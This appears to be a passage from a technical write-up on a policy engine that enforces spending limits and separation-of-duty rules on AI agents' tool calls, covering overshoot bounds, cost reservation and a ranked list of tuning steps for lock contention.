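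A local copy can still keep the overshoot within a known limit. Suppose $n$ processes share a budget, each makes one call at a time, and no call costs more than $c$. If each process reports its spending and refreshes its copy before its next call, it can miss at most one unfinished call from each of the others. The total overshoot is then at most

$$(n-1)c.$$

With five agents and calls of up to 10 cents, spending can exceed the limit by up to 40 cents. A company that must not spend more than $2 can set the limit at $1.60 and still use the fast copy. If updates arrive late, more calls can go uncounted, and the excess can be more than 40 cents.

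This works for money because a margin can absorb a small excess. A duty can't be divided, so the only possible margin would be to forbid the first duty as well. For vendor 311, the engine can therefore use a local copy to refuse a call that conflicts with a completed action, but not to approve a call.

Strict spending limits can block affordable calls. A call's price is unknown until it finishes, so the system must reserve an estimate, and Khan's default estimate was four to six times the real cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the estimate close to the real cost but added about one to two seconds per call. Lost replies make the problem worse. The agent runtime described in *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reserved amount if a call may have run and no better measurement is available.

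### Tuning in order of effect

Before changing anything, the company should measure how long calls hold each key and what share of calls needs the busiest one. If that key runs at less than half its ceiling, there is little to gain. Otherwise, these steps usually help most in this order:

1. *Move slow work out of the lock.* Replacing a lock held during a 2-second tool call with two 12-millisecond transactions raises the ceiling from 0.5 to about 42 actions a second. For a half-hour approval, the gain is about 75,000-fold.
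2. *Split the busiest key.* If half of all calls need one key, dividing it evenly in two can double the total. The split must not separate calls that conflict, so a spending limit can be divided but `duty:payables:311` can't.
3. *Shorten the check.* An index on the history and fewer trips to the database reduce $h$ directly. Halving $h$ doubles the ceiling for every key.
4. *Stop repeating work needlessly.* The engine should retry its own check without calling the model again, and ignore changes that don't affect the answer.
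5. *Add decision servers.* This helps only when processing power is the bottleneck, because calls with the same key still have to take turns.

The company should rerun the forced test after each step, because a change that shortens the lock can easily leave the read of the history outside the lock.
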